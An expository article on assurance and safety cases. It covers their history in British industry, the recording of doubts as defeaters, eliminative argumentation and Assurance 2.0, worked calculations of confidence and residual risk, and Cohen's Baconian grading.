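# Quantifying confidence in assurance arguments: defeaters, eliminative argumentation and Bayesian networks

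## What an assurance argument is and what confidence in it means

An assurance argument is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system, for example that a reactor's shutdown system will work when needed. The argument and its evidence form an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Usually the company that builds or runs the system writes the case, and an assessor or regulator examines it before the system goes into service. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that testers cannot try every path through even a medium-sized program, and that engineers know a system and its surroundings only in part. The case therefore never proves the claim, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed ways to quantify the doubt that remains.

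### Why Britain turned to safety cases

Early safety law mostly specified what owners had to build. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required every seam to have at least two outlets. By the early 1970s, after a century of such lawmaking, Britain had nine main groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments. Lord Robens, who chaired a government inquiry into health and safety law, called this "too much law of the wrong type", according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*. A new regulation under the main acts took an average of five years to go from first draft to coming into force. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) adds the inquiry's other complaint, that detailed rules encouraged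 people to comply without thinking.

Robens recommended in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals without prescribing how to meet them. An operator then has to explain why its chosen means are good enough, and this explanation is called a safety case.

Disasters prompted much of the later spread of safety cases. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. From 1984 British manufacturers with major chemical hazards had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry stayed outside this system until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was for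 operators to submit a safety case for every installation. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, but the fall alone doesn't show how much of it safety cases caused.

The nuclear industry had started earlier, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and it also introduced the explicit argument. Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American reactor type whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. Through the 1990s they also gave that argument a layered structure, because reviewers of long prose cases kept having to extract the reasoning themselves.

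*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries (automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railways). American regulators also ask for safety cases for infusion pumps. Safety cases have a mixed record. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) describes an operator who, while preparing the case for a 1970s oil platform, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications. But Sujan and colleagues report criticism that safety cases have at times encouraged a "tick-box" attitude and so contributed to accidents.

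### The parts of an argument

Take an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A much simplified argument for it could follow the two-hazard pattern that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, use as their first example:

- **Top claim:** the pump is safe to use on a hospital ward.
- **Subclaim A:** the pump cannot deliver an overdose. *Evidence:* test results for the flow limiter.
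- **Subclaim B:** the pump cannot push air into the vein. *Evidence:* test results for the air detector.
- **Side-claim:** overdose and air are the only ways in which the pump can harm a patient. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis.

An argument step goes from a set of subclaims to the claim above them. A real case has many layers of steps, with each subclaim supported by further subclaims until the argument reaches evidence. Without the side-claim, A and B support the claim that the pump is safe but do not guarantee it, and logicians call such a step inductive. With the side-claim, the step is deductive, which means that if A, B and the side-claim are all true, the top claim must be true.

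The side-claim in this example is false, because a pump that stops without warning can also kill. Bloomfield and Rushby observe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that side-claims like this one are often the main source of the remaining doubt, so they want them written out separately. Their earlier paper, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), asked for deductive steps wherever possible so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". If a reviewer records the stopped pump as a specific reason to doubt the argument, that reason is called a defeater.

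Engineers usually draw assurance arguments as boxes joined by arrows, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, uses the word "goal" for a claim and "strategy" for an argument step. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the London firm Adelard. The notations differ in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. The larger difference, according to Rushby, is that CAE users write more about why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the argument.

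### What "95% confident" means

Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One in 1,000 is a limit on the probability that the system fails when it is called on, and 95% is the engineer's probability that the true failure rate is below that limit. Neither figure measures how good the engineer's reasons are, since the 95% could come from thousands of well-run tests or from a vague memory of a similar system. Goodenough and colleagues ask whether confidence should measure how likely a claim is to be true or how justified people are in believing it.

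Writers on the subject shift between using confidence to mean belief that a claim is true and belief that the argument adequately supports it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, adopt the definition of confidence as degree of belief in the top claim, but then explain a confidence of zero as zero probability that the argument adequately supports it. These differ because a worthless argument can have a true conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as a subjective probability that the claim is true, and address justification by requiring assessors to check the logic and the recorded doubts before assigning probabilities.

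The failure rate and the confidence do affect each other, and the effect is larger than most people would guess. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, treat the system's probability of failure on demand, $p$, as an unknown quantity and describe an expert's beliefs about it by a density $f(p)$. The expert's probability that the system fails on the next demand is then the average

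$$\int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp .$$

Few experts can supply a whole density. Suppose one will say only that $p$ lies below some bound $y$ with confidence $1-x$. The most pessimistic density that fits this statement puts all of the $1-x$ at $y$ itself and all of the doubt $x$ at $p=1$, where the system always fails. The average cannot then exceed

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy .$$

For the engineer with 95% confidence in one failure per 1,000 demands, this comes to 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051. The statement guarantees no better than roughly one failure in 20 demands, because the 5% doubt is much larger than the claimed failure rate. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that to guarantee one in 1,000 by arguing for a rate ten times better, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in one failure per 10,000.

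That bound is deliberately harsh, since a system that misses its target rarely fails every time. Milder assumptions still leave a gap. In one of their models, the most likely failure probability is 0.003, but the expert is only about 67% sure that the true value is below 0.01, and the average is 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real safety function. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, yet the average failure probability implied by its answers was 0.01.

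### Probability inside a claim and probability about a claim

In some nuclear cases the top claim contains a probability, such as a limit on failures per demand. The evidence and the lower claims contain probabilities too, and a theory of statistical testing connects them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal assessment. In external assessment, the top claim is unconditional, for instance that the software is correct, and the assessors state separately how strongly they believe it.

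Barrett and colleagues compare the external kind to a weather forecaster's track record. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, we can have 95% confidence in the prediction. This confidence is separate from any probability in the forecast itself, such as a 70% chance of rain. A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. "This system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, whereas a claim that the chance of damage above some sum is at most 1% is weaker and may deserve much more.

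A related distinction is between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in people's knowledge of it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain, and studying the coin won't change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty. If the person tossing the coin doesn't know whether it is fair, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which inspecting the coin or tossing it a few hundred times would reduce. Similarly, more testing of a machine improves the engineers' knowledge of its failure rate but doesn't change the rate unless they fix something.

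Some experts used to insist that reliability was meaningless for software, because a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when those inputs will occur. British nuclear regulation already rested on the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. A study group that included two of these three researchers proposed a companion principle, that people should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that the claimed figure is true. Regulators had not adopted it by 2007.

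### Why some people want a number and others distrust it

The most practical reason to estimate confidence is to know when to stop assurance work. Assurance costs money, and industries already vary the effort with the danger. Under DO-178B, a 1993 guideline for aircraft software, developers had to meet 66 objectives for the most critical software, at Level A, but only 28 at Level D, three levels lower. An estimate of confidence would let developers see what they lose by dropping an objective. Bloomfield and Rushby also want numbers for comparing arguments and for finding the premises that most affect confidence in the conclusion.

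Expressing probability in words can mislead readers badly. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. They chose this over writing "three out of ten", according to Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War*, a report of a talk on the episode. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what probability "a fair chance" suggests, the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. A typical reader would therefore have thought the plan twice as likely to succeed as the Joint Chiefs did.

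The usual counterexample is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Officials had also treated evidence of a problem as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, which were not designed to erode. Because the erosion on one flight reached only a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, officials wrote of a "safety factor of three".

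Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a case where unjustified precision overrode sound qualitative concerns. This is partly fair, but Feynman criticized the managers more than the use of numbers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 reasonable for mature rockets. NASA officials set such statistics aside for crewed flight and appealed to "engineering judgment". Better use of numbers would have helped them, though Challenger is still a reason to distrust a figure that nobody can trace back to evidence.

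Graydon and Holloway warn that, even when everyone is honest, the "seductive appearance of computational rigor" may lead decision-makers to trust a result that is nonsense. Their review for NASA found that many of the proposed calculations can give implausible answers. The interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports a further difficulty among practitioners, which it labels "confidence in confidence". An analyst who has arrived at a level of confidence may still wonder whether to trust it.

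### Why AI developers took up safety cases

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are in a position similar to the one Robens described. The technology changes quickly, and Barrett and colleagues note that developers have no equivalent of the aircraft and car standards that set how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk. A safety case lets a developer choose its own evidence, provided it explains why that evidence is enough. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to deploying each future generation of systems only after a safety case has passed internal review.

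The other reason was the precedent of industries that already used the method, which the early proposals cited. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the safety-engineering side in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI developers have so far adopted rather little of those industries' practice. Aircraft engineers argue from decisions made throughout design and development as well as from tests, while AI safety cases have mostly relied on tests of a finished model. The three authors think the precedent supports safety cases for AI only to the extent that developers adopt the practice and not only the name.

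## Recording doubts as defeaters and deciding what to do with those that remain

Engineers write doubts into an assurance argument mainly to protect themselves from confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever supports what they already believe. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, investigators found that this habit had ruined its safety case. Because the fleet had flown for 30 years, everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the case as paperwork. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, use the Nimrod to argue that a diagram made only of claims and evidence gives readers little reason to question it. They want engineers to include the reasons for doubt in the argument too, as defeaters.

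### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater can target a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The distinction comes from philosophers who studied defeasible reasoning, which is sensible to accept but could be overturned by new information. Goodenough and colleagues write such an inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where the dots show that nobody can ever complete the list of exceptions.

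In 1958 Stephen Toulmin argued that formal logic misdescribes everyday argument, in which people also have to defend the step from their data to their claim. John Pollock later developed a theory of the exceptions to such arguments, which he called defeaters. He distinguished defeaters that rebut the conclusion from those that undercut the inference. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, also covers attacks on the premises, which he calls undermining. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three with an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

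- A rebutting defeater is that Harry has renounced his citizenship. The conclusion is then false.
- An undermining defeater is that Harry was really born in London. The evidence is then false.
- An undercutting defeater is that Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda. Birth there doesn't make such a child British, so the inference fails.

Only the renunciation shows that Harry isn't British. A man born in London may well be British, and a child of foreign parents may have acquired citizenship later. Goodenough and colleagues still treat all three as reasons for doubt that the engineer has to remove, because they want to know whether the argument justifies belief in its conclusion. GSN has an extension for recording challenges to an argument, but according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025) it covers only rebutting and undercutting defeaters.

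### Eliminating doubts about 4,603 tests

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method based on defeaters called eliminative argumentation. Its principle goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people can establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In this method, a successful test counts as support only when the engineer can say which reason for doubt it removes.

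Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, starts from the claim that a system is acceptably reliable. He defines this as a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. Suppose a company wants to support the claim by testing, and runs 4,603 tests without a failure. If the system fails on a proportion $p$ of demands and the tests are independent, the probability of $n$ tests in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$ this gives

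$$0.999^{4603} \approx 0.009999,$$

which is just under 1%, and a less reliable system would have an even smaller chance of passing them all. A system that misses the target would therefore produce so clean a record less than 1% of the time. Statisticians express this as 99% confidence that $p$ is below 0.001. With 4,602 tests the probability is 0.010009, slightly too high.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), however, gives 4,602 tests for the same target. This number comes from treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing, then updating on the results. Here the 99% is a degree of belief in the claim, whereas in the calculation above it describes how rarely a bad system would pass.

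Both calculations assume that the oracle, meaning whatever judges the test results, reports a failure exactly when there is one. They also assume that each test case comes up as often as it would in real operation. An eliminative argument brings such assumptions into the open:

1. Ask what would contradict the claim. The rebutting defeater is "unless the system fails at least once in 4,603 random tests". One failure wouldn't prove that $p$ is above 0.001, but it would cut the confidence to about 94%, and the claim demands 99%.
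2. Look for evidence that eliminates this defeater. Here it is the test log, which contains no failures.
3. Ask why the evidence might be wrong. The oracle may have overlooked a failure, the engineers may have chosen the tests in a biased way, or they may have tested a version of the software that differs from the one they will install. These are undermining defeaters.
4. Write down the inference rule, which is "if there are no failures in 4,603 random tests, the system is acceptably reliable", and ask when it would not hold. An undercutting defeater is that the tests missed important conditions, such as a kind of demand that has never yet occurred at the plant.
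5. Do the same for each new claim and piece of evidence until every branch has ended.

Whether a doubt undermines or undercuts can depend on how the author words the evidence, but the label matters little as long as somebody records the doubt. Suppose the evidence is worded as "4,603 tests drawn at random from real use". A biased selection makes that description false and so undermines it. If the wording is only "4,603 tests", the description stays true and the same bias undercuts the inference. Goodenough treats poor test selection as undermining, while Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, treat a very similar worry, that the users in a log of keypad errors were atypical, as undercutting.

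Reviewers could raise doubts forever, but in practice they end a branch when they reach a claim so obvious that they see no credible doubt left. In the keypad example, one doubt is that the experts who looked for ambiguous key markings may have done the review poorly. Its branch ends at the claim that they followed accepted practice for such reviews. Diemert and colleagues mark this kind of ending "OK". They mark a doubt "residual" when it remains and the author accepts it. For the 4,603 tests, a matching digital fingerprint could show that the installed software is the version the engineers tested, and that branch could end with "OK". The doubt about demands that have never occurred would probably stay residual, since no log of past operation can settle it.

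Investigation sometimes confirms a defeater. If a system turns out to fail at low temperatures, Goodenough and colleagues say the only choices are to fix the system or to change the claim so that it excludes use below freezing. Weakening a claim can also help when there is too little evidence for the original one. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally required the protection software to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. By the calculation above, showing it with 99% confidence through testing alone would have taken about 46,000 failure-free runs. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and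 later testing supported it.

Even a mathematical proof has defeaters when someone uses it as evidence about a physical system. In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) use the example of a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, whose long side must be exactly 5. Their claim about a real triangle is that the long side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. The defeaters are that the real sides and angle may differ from those in the proof. If the short sides are known to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, each with 99% confidence, they calculate only 66% confidence in the claim. They must widen the margin to 0.05 to restore 99% confidence.

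### How Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters

Assurance 2.0 starts from a positive argument for the top claim, which people then challenge with defeaters. Its standard is indefeasibility, which means assessors must judge the argument sound and be satisfied that no credible new information would change that judgement. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how an assessor can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of the diagram. Somebody must later either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific counterclaim, with its own small argument that confirms or refutes it.

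The method grades each claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim at the top of an argument step is true if all its subclaims and its side-claim are true, and is otherwise unsupported. A single doubt that nobody has investigated makes the claim it challenges unsupported, and every claim above that one then becomes unsupported too, including the top claim. The grades only show which parts of the argument people still contest.

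A false subclaim likewise leaves the claim above it unsupported but does not make that claim false. If the air detector on an infusion pump doesn't work, the argument that the pump cannot push air into a vein fails, but the pump may be safe for some other reason. Logicians call the mistake of concluding that the pump is unsafe "denying the antecedent".

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish exploratory defeaters from exact ones. An exploratory defeater only has to cast doubt on part of the argument. An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to, and that claim has no supporting argument apart from the defeater. The two kinds affect the challenged claim differently:

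| Grade of the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| True | Claim becomes unsupported | Claim becomes false |
| Unsupported | Claim becomes unsupported | Claim becomes unsupported |
| False | Claim keeps the grade it would have had anyway | Claim becomes true |

Defeaters can also have defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The positive argument has subclaims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim that these three cases are sufficient. An assessor attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim, which is that the parts may work now but soon fail. Early failure of any one of them would confirm this defeater. The assessor then counters the doubt about the bulb with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", and supports it with evidence that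 the bulb is an LED.

The claim that the bulb will soon wear out is now false. But nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the exploratory defeater remains unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks its target. The side-claim becomes unsupported, and so does the claim that the light is OK. The electrician has learned that the argument covered only the present and adds a branch about the future.

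A defeater aimed at another defeater has to add something new. Answering "the bulb is faulty" with "it is not true that the bulb is faulty" only repeats the original claim. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend attacking a premise of the argument for the first defeater, as the assessor did with the LED.

If investigation confirms a first-level defeater, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the system. A refuted defeater drops out of the assessment, but the developers can keep it as a comment for later readers with the same worry. In 2024 the method's software could spread an "unsupported" status through a case but couldn't yet process refutations. GSN leaves it to experts to judge how far a defeat spreads.

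### One argument in two styles

An exact defeater lets an author write an eliminative argument inside Assurance 2.0. For example, the author states the claim "the light is OK" and attaches the exact defeater "the light is not OK". The author then lists a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring under the defeater as the faults that could make it true. If the author refutes all of them, the defeater is false and the claim is true.

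Write $B$, $S$ and $W$ for a sound bulb, switch and wiring, and $L$ for a working light. The positive argument relies on the step

$$B \land S \land W \Rightarrow L,$$

while the eliminative argument relies on

$$\lnot L \Rightarrow \lnot B \lor \lnot S \lor \lnot W.$$

These are logically equivalent, and both require that there is no fourth way for the light to fail. Neither implies that $\lnot L$ follows from $\lnot B \lor \lnot S \lor \lnot W$, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an author who wants to use that step must justify it separately.

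The choice of style therefore affects what people notice more than what the argument proves. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments but accept that negative ones can help against complacency. Users of eliminative argumentation have also come to accept some positive argument. The original version did not allow a claim to be supported with subclaims, but Diemert and colleagues now permit this because they found it useful in practice.

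### Deciding which doubts to accept

Real systems nearly always leave some residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let developers accept a residual doubt only if they show that its risk is below some threshold. The risk here combines the likelihood that the developers were wrong to accept the doubt with the worst that could happen if they were. They use four classes:

- A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold by itself. Developers cannot accept it, and have to eliminate or mitigate it.
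- A minor doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many doubts like it might together exceed the threshold.
- Minor doubts are manageable as a group if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- A negligible doubt stays below the threshold even together with many similar ones. Style warnings from a code-checking program are an example.

At the final assessment, only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones should remain.

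A calculation of expected risk shows how minor doubts add up. Let $P(\text{ok})$ be the probability that all the accepted doubts are harmless, $R(\text{ok})$ the risk if they are, and $R(\text{not ok})$ the risk if they aren't. The overall risk is

$$R = P(\text{ok})\,R(\text{ok}) + (1 - P(\text{ok}))\,R(\text{not ok}).$$

Suppose that a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it, has produced warnings that human reviewers dismissed as false alarms. Each dismissed warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a real fault. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 if there is no hidden fault and 1 in 100 if there is at least one. For a single warning,

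$$R = 0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00011,$$

so accepting it raises the risk by about a tenth. If the warnings are independent of one another, larger numbers of them give:

| Dismissed warnings | $P(\text{ok})$ | Yearly risk $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.00011 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.00020 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.00104 |

Ten warnings double the risk, and a hundred multiply it by ten. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of example and judge, without a calculation, that ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Independence is a strong assumption here. If a single reviewer with a blind spot dismissed all hundred, mistakes would tend to cluster. A case would then be more likely to have no hidden faults than in the table, but if it had any, it would probably have several.

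If $R(\text{not ok})$ is 1, which means certain failure, the formula for $R$ becomes Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's pessimistic bound $x + y - xy$, with $x = 1 - P(\text{ok})$ and $y = R(\text{ok})$.

Some residual doubts concern the world outside the argument, such as whether people will use a system under the conditions its developers assumed. Barrett and colleagues add a category for these, contextual doubt, and suggest monitoring the system in operation as one way to manage them.

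### Defeaters in practice

Diemert and colleagues plan for doubts that later evidence may reduce, and call this incremental assurance. They write evidence that doesn't exist yet into the argument, mark it as unavailable, and state how much confidence it would add. In their small example, the defeater is that a sorting routine has a bug. Code inspection and unit tests are available, and together they give moderate confidence that the routine has no bug. A formal proof, not yet available, would raise this to high. They applied the same pattern to part of a safety case for an air traffic control system. The grades "moderate" and "high" come from engineering judgement, and how to combine them when doubts remain was still a research question in 2023.

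BlackBerry QNX has used several of the methods on the same product, an operating system for safety-critical uses. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared six assurance cases, each using both GSN and a Bayesian belief network, a graph that combines probabilities. All six satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification the company used eliminative induction. It found that reviewers could now doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, which seemed to make the case more honest. It also remarked that this openness may not suit a company trying to get an inadequate product approved. This is one company's impression of its own work. Auditors had accepted the earlier cases too, so we can't tell from their approval which method finds more faults.

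### Doubts that nobody listed

Refuting every doubt on a list is not enough if the list is incomplete. Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts merely replaces the question "Do the sub-claims completely support the top-level claim?" with the question of whether anybody has missed a doubt. They record the possibility of a missed doubt as an undercutting defeater in its own right. The argument's author might answer it by arguing that experienced people searched for doubts systematically, but some doubt will always remain.

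In the test example, suppose assessors have eliminated every listed defeater for the 4,603 tests but think there is a 5% chance that some unlisted flaw makes the tests worthless. If they treat the 99% as a degree of belief, they can guarantee a confidence of only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Ten times as many tests would bring the 99% very close to 100%, but the guaranteed confidence would still be no higher than 95%. Bishop and colleagues note that confidence is easy to compute when the only doubt is about the amount of testing, whereas doubt about the assumptions usually requires expert judgement.

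The 5% has to come from outside the argument, ideally from a record of how often reviewers who had eliminated every listed doubt in earlier cases later turned out to have missed something. Indefeasibility doesn't remove the problem. It requires people to be satisfied that no doubt is missing, but Bloomfield and colleagues concede that this judgement may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect.

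Goodenough and colleagues reply in their 2013 paper that every safety case is open to revision when new information arrives, and that their method only makes this explicit. That seems right, and a written list of doubts helps an outsider spot a gap. But a long list of eliminated doubts can look more complete than it is.

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models could find the doubts that people miss. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) studied only that model and looked at eliminative arguments. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, so its performance is a poor guide to what models can do now. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had models review assurance cases written in GSN and used the notation's extension for challenges to represent the defeaters.

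Experts can judge whether the doubts a model generates are sensible and check whether they include the ones the experts already know. Neither check can reveal doubts that both the experts and the model have missed. One way around this would be to give a model old safety cases for systems that later failed for an unforeseen reason, and see whether its output includes that reason. The model's training data would have to exclude the accident reports.

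Doubts that are easy to generate also cause problems. In Assurance 2.0 every doubt blocks the top claim until somebody has dealt with it, so a model that produces hundreds of weak doubts creates a lot of work for the assessors. A developer could also deliberately choose weak doubts, because refuting them is easy and makes the case look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it, its severity and, if the developers dismiss it, their grounds.

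### Does eliminating a doubt raise confidence or only restore it?

Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence in a claim grows with each defeater the engineer eliminates, and they express that confidence as the number eliminated out of the number identified. Bloomfield and colleagues hold that refuting an exploratory defeater returns the argument to its earlier state, and they assess its claims "as if the defeater were absent". *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, similarly allows a defeater only to lower confidence in the claim it challenges, so refuting the defeater can at most cancel that reduction.

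Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what the assessor believed beforehand. Let $d$ be the probability that a defeater is true, $a$ the probability of the claim if the defeater is false, and $b$ the probability of the claim if it is true. Confidence in the claim before anyone investigates is

$$(1-d)\,a + d\,b .$$

With $d = 0.2$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.40$, this comes to 0.84. An assessor who had already allowed for the doubt starts at 84%, and refuting the defeater raises this to 95%. An assessor who had never thought of the doubt starts at 95%, drops to 84% on hearing of it, and returns to 95% after the refutation. Only the first assessor ends up more confident than at the start.

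By the same formula, refuting the doubt raises confidence by $d(a-b)$, here from 84% to 95%. The rise is large only if the doubt was plausible and would have damaged the claim. If $d$ were 0.001, the rise would be about 0.05 of a percentage point. Confidence-inflating defeaters are therefore a problem mostly for methods that count doubts without weighing them.

If refuting a defeater only restores the earlier confidence, a case that nobody has questioned gets the same grade as one that has survived a hundred serious challenges. Bloomfield and colleagues can answer that surviving those challenges gives people better grounds for judging the argument indefeasible. On this view, the challenges raise confidence in the side-claim that nobody has overlooked an important doubt. For the 4,603 tests, a search that reduced the chance of an unlisted flaw from 5% to 2% would raise the guaranteed confidence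 from 94% to 97%, which further testing alone could not do.

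## Baconian probability: grading a claim by the doubts eliminated

Goodenough and colleagues call their count of eliminated doubts a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. Bacon complained that people draw conclusions from too few facts when they merely list cases that agree with a theory. He proposed compiling three tables instead. In a study of heat, for example, the first table lists hot things, such as the sun's rays and lightning, the second lists similar things that lack heat, and the third lists things whose heat varies. The investigator then looks for a property that is present when heat is present, absent when heat is absent, and rises and falls with it.

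In Baconian probability, support for a theory grows with the variety of circumstances in which it holds, but repeating the same observation adds little. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, notes that Bacon meant to establish degrees of certainty but left no method for assigning them.

### Cohen's ordered tests

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked out such a method in the 1970s. In his method of relevant variables, each field of research has a list of the kinds of circumstance that can falsify its generalisations. Researchers sort these variables from most to least likely to falsify a generalisation. They then design a series of tests, each varying the next variable on the list as well as all the earlier ones.

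Cohen's example was the work of Karl von Frisch, who was the first to show that honeybees see colour, according to Scientific American's *Inside the Wonderful World of Bee Cognition*. Von Frisch placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have come back because of the smell, the shape or the brightness of the card, so he varied these too. A simplified series of tests could look like this:

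1. The bees return to the blue card under ordinary conditions.
2. They still choose the blue card when it lies among grey cards of many shades, so brightness alone cannot be guiding them.
3. They choose it among the grey cards when the smell varies as well.
4. They choose it when brightness, smell and shape all vary.

If the hypothesis that bees see colour passes the first three tests and nobody has run the fourth, its grade is 3|4, read as "three out of four". If another insect remembers only how bright the card was, the hypothesis that it sees colour would pass the first test, fail the second and stay at 1|4. Both hypotheses undergo the same tests in the same order, so the one about bees has passed every test the other has passed, and two more.

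In *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, a memoir of the philosopher, Levi (2008) explains that a hypothesis keeps the grade it has earned even if it fails a later test. The hypothesis still holds in the circumstances that the earlier tests covered. Repeating a test can lower a grade, by showing that an earlier result was a mistake, but it can't raise one. For example, we would learn nothing about smell by repeating the second test with a thousand more bees.

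The same is true of statistical claims. Adding more tests to the 4,603 under the same conditions raises statistical confidence but not the grade, which depends on whether the result also holds under other conditions, such as different kinds of demand or different temperatures. Cohen remarked that anyone willing to pay can have a larger sample, but that a higher grade also depends on the result of the harder test.

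### What the grades mean

Cohen's grades follow different rules from ordinary probabilities. Levi gives the two main ones. Writing $B(H)$ for the grade of a claim $H$, the rule for two claims together is

$$B(H \land F) = \min\big(B(H),\,B(F)\big),$$

and the rule for a claim and its negation is

$$\text{if } B(H) > 0, \text{ then } B(\lnot H) = 0 .$$

If $H$ has grade 3|5 and $F$ has grade 2|5 on the same series of tests, "both $H$ and $F$" has grade 2|5. Adding a third claim with grade 3|5 leaves the grade at 2|5, whereas the ordinary probability of a conjunction usually falls with each added claim.

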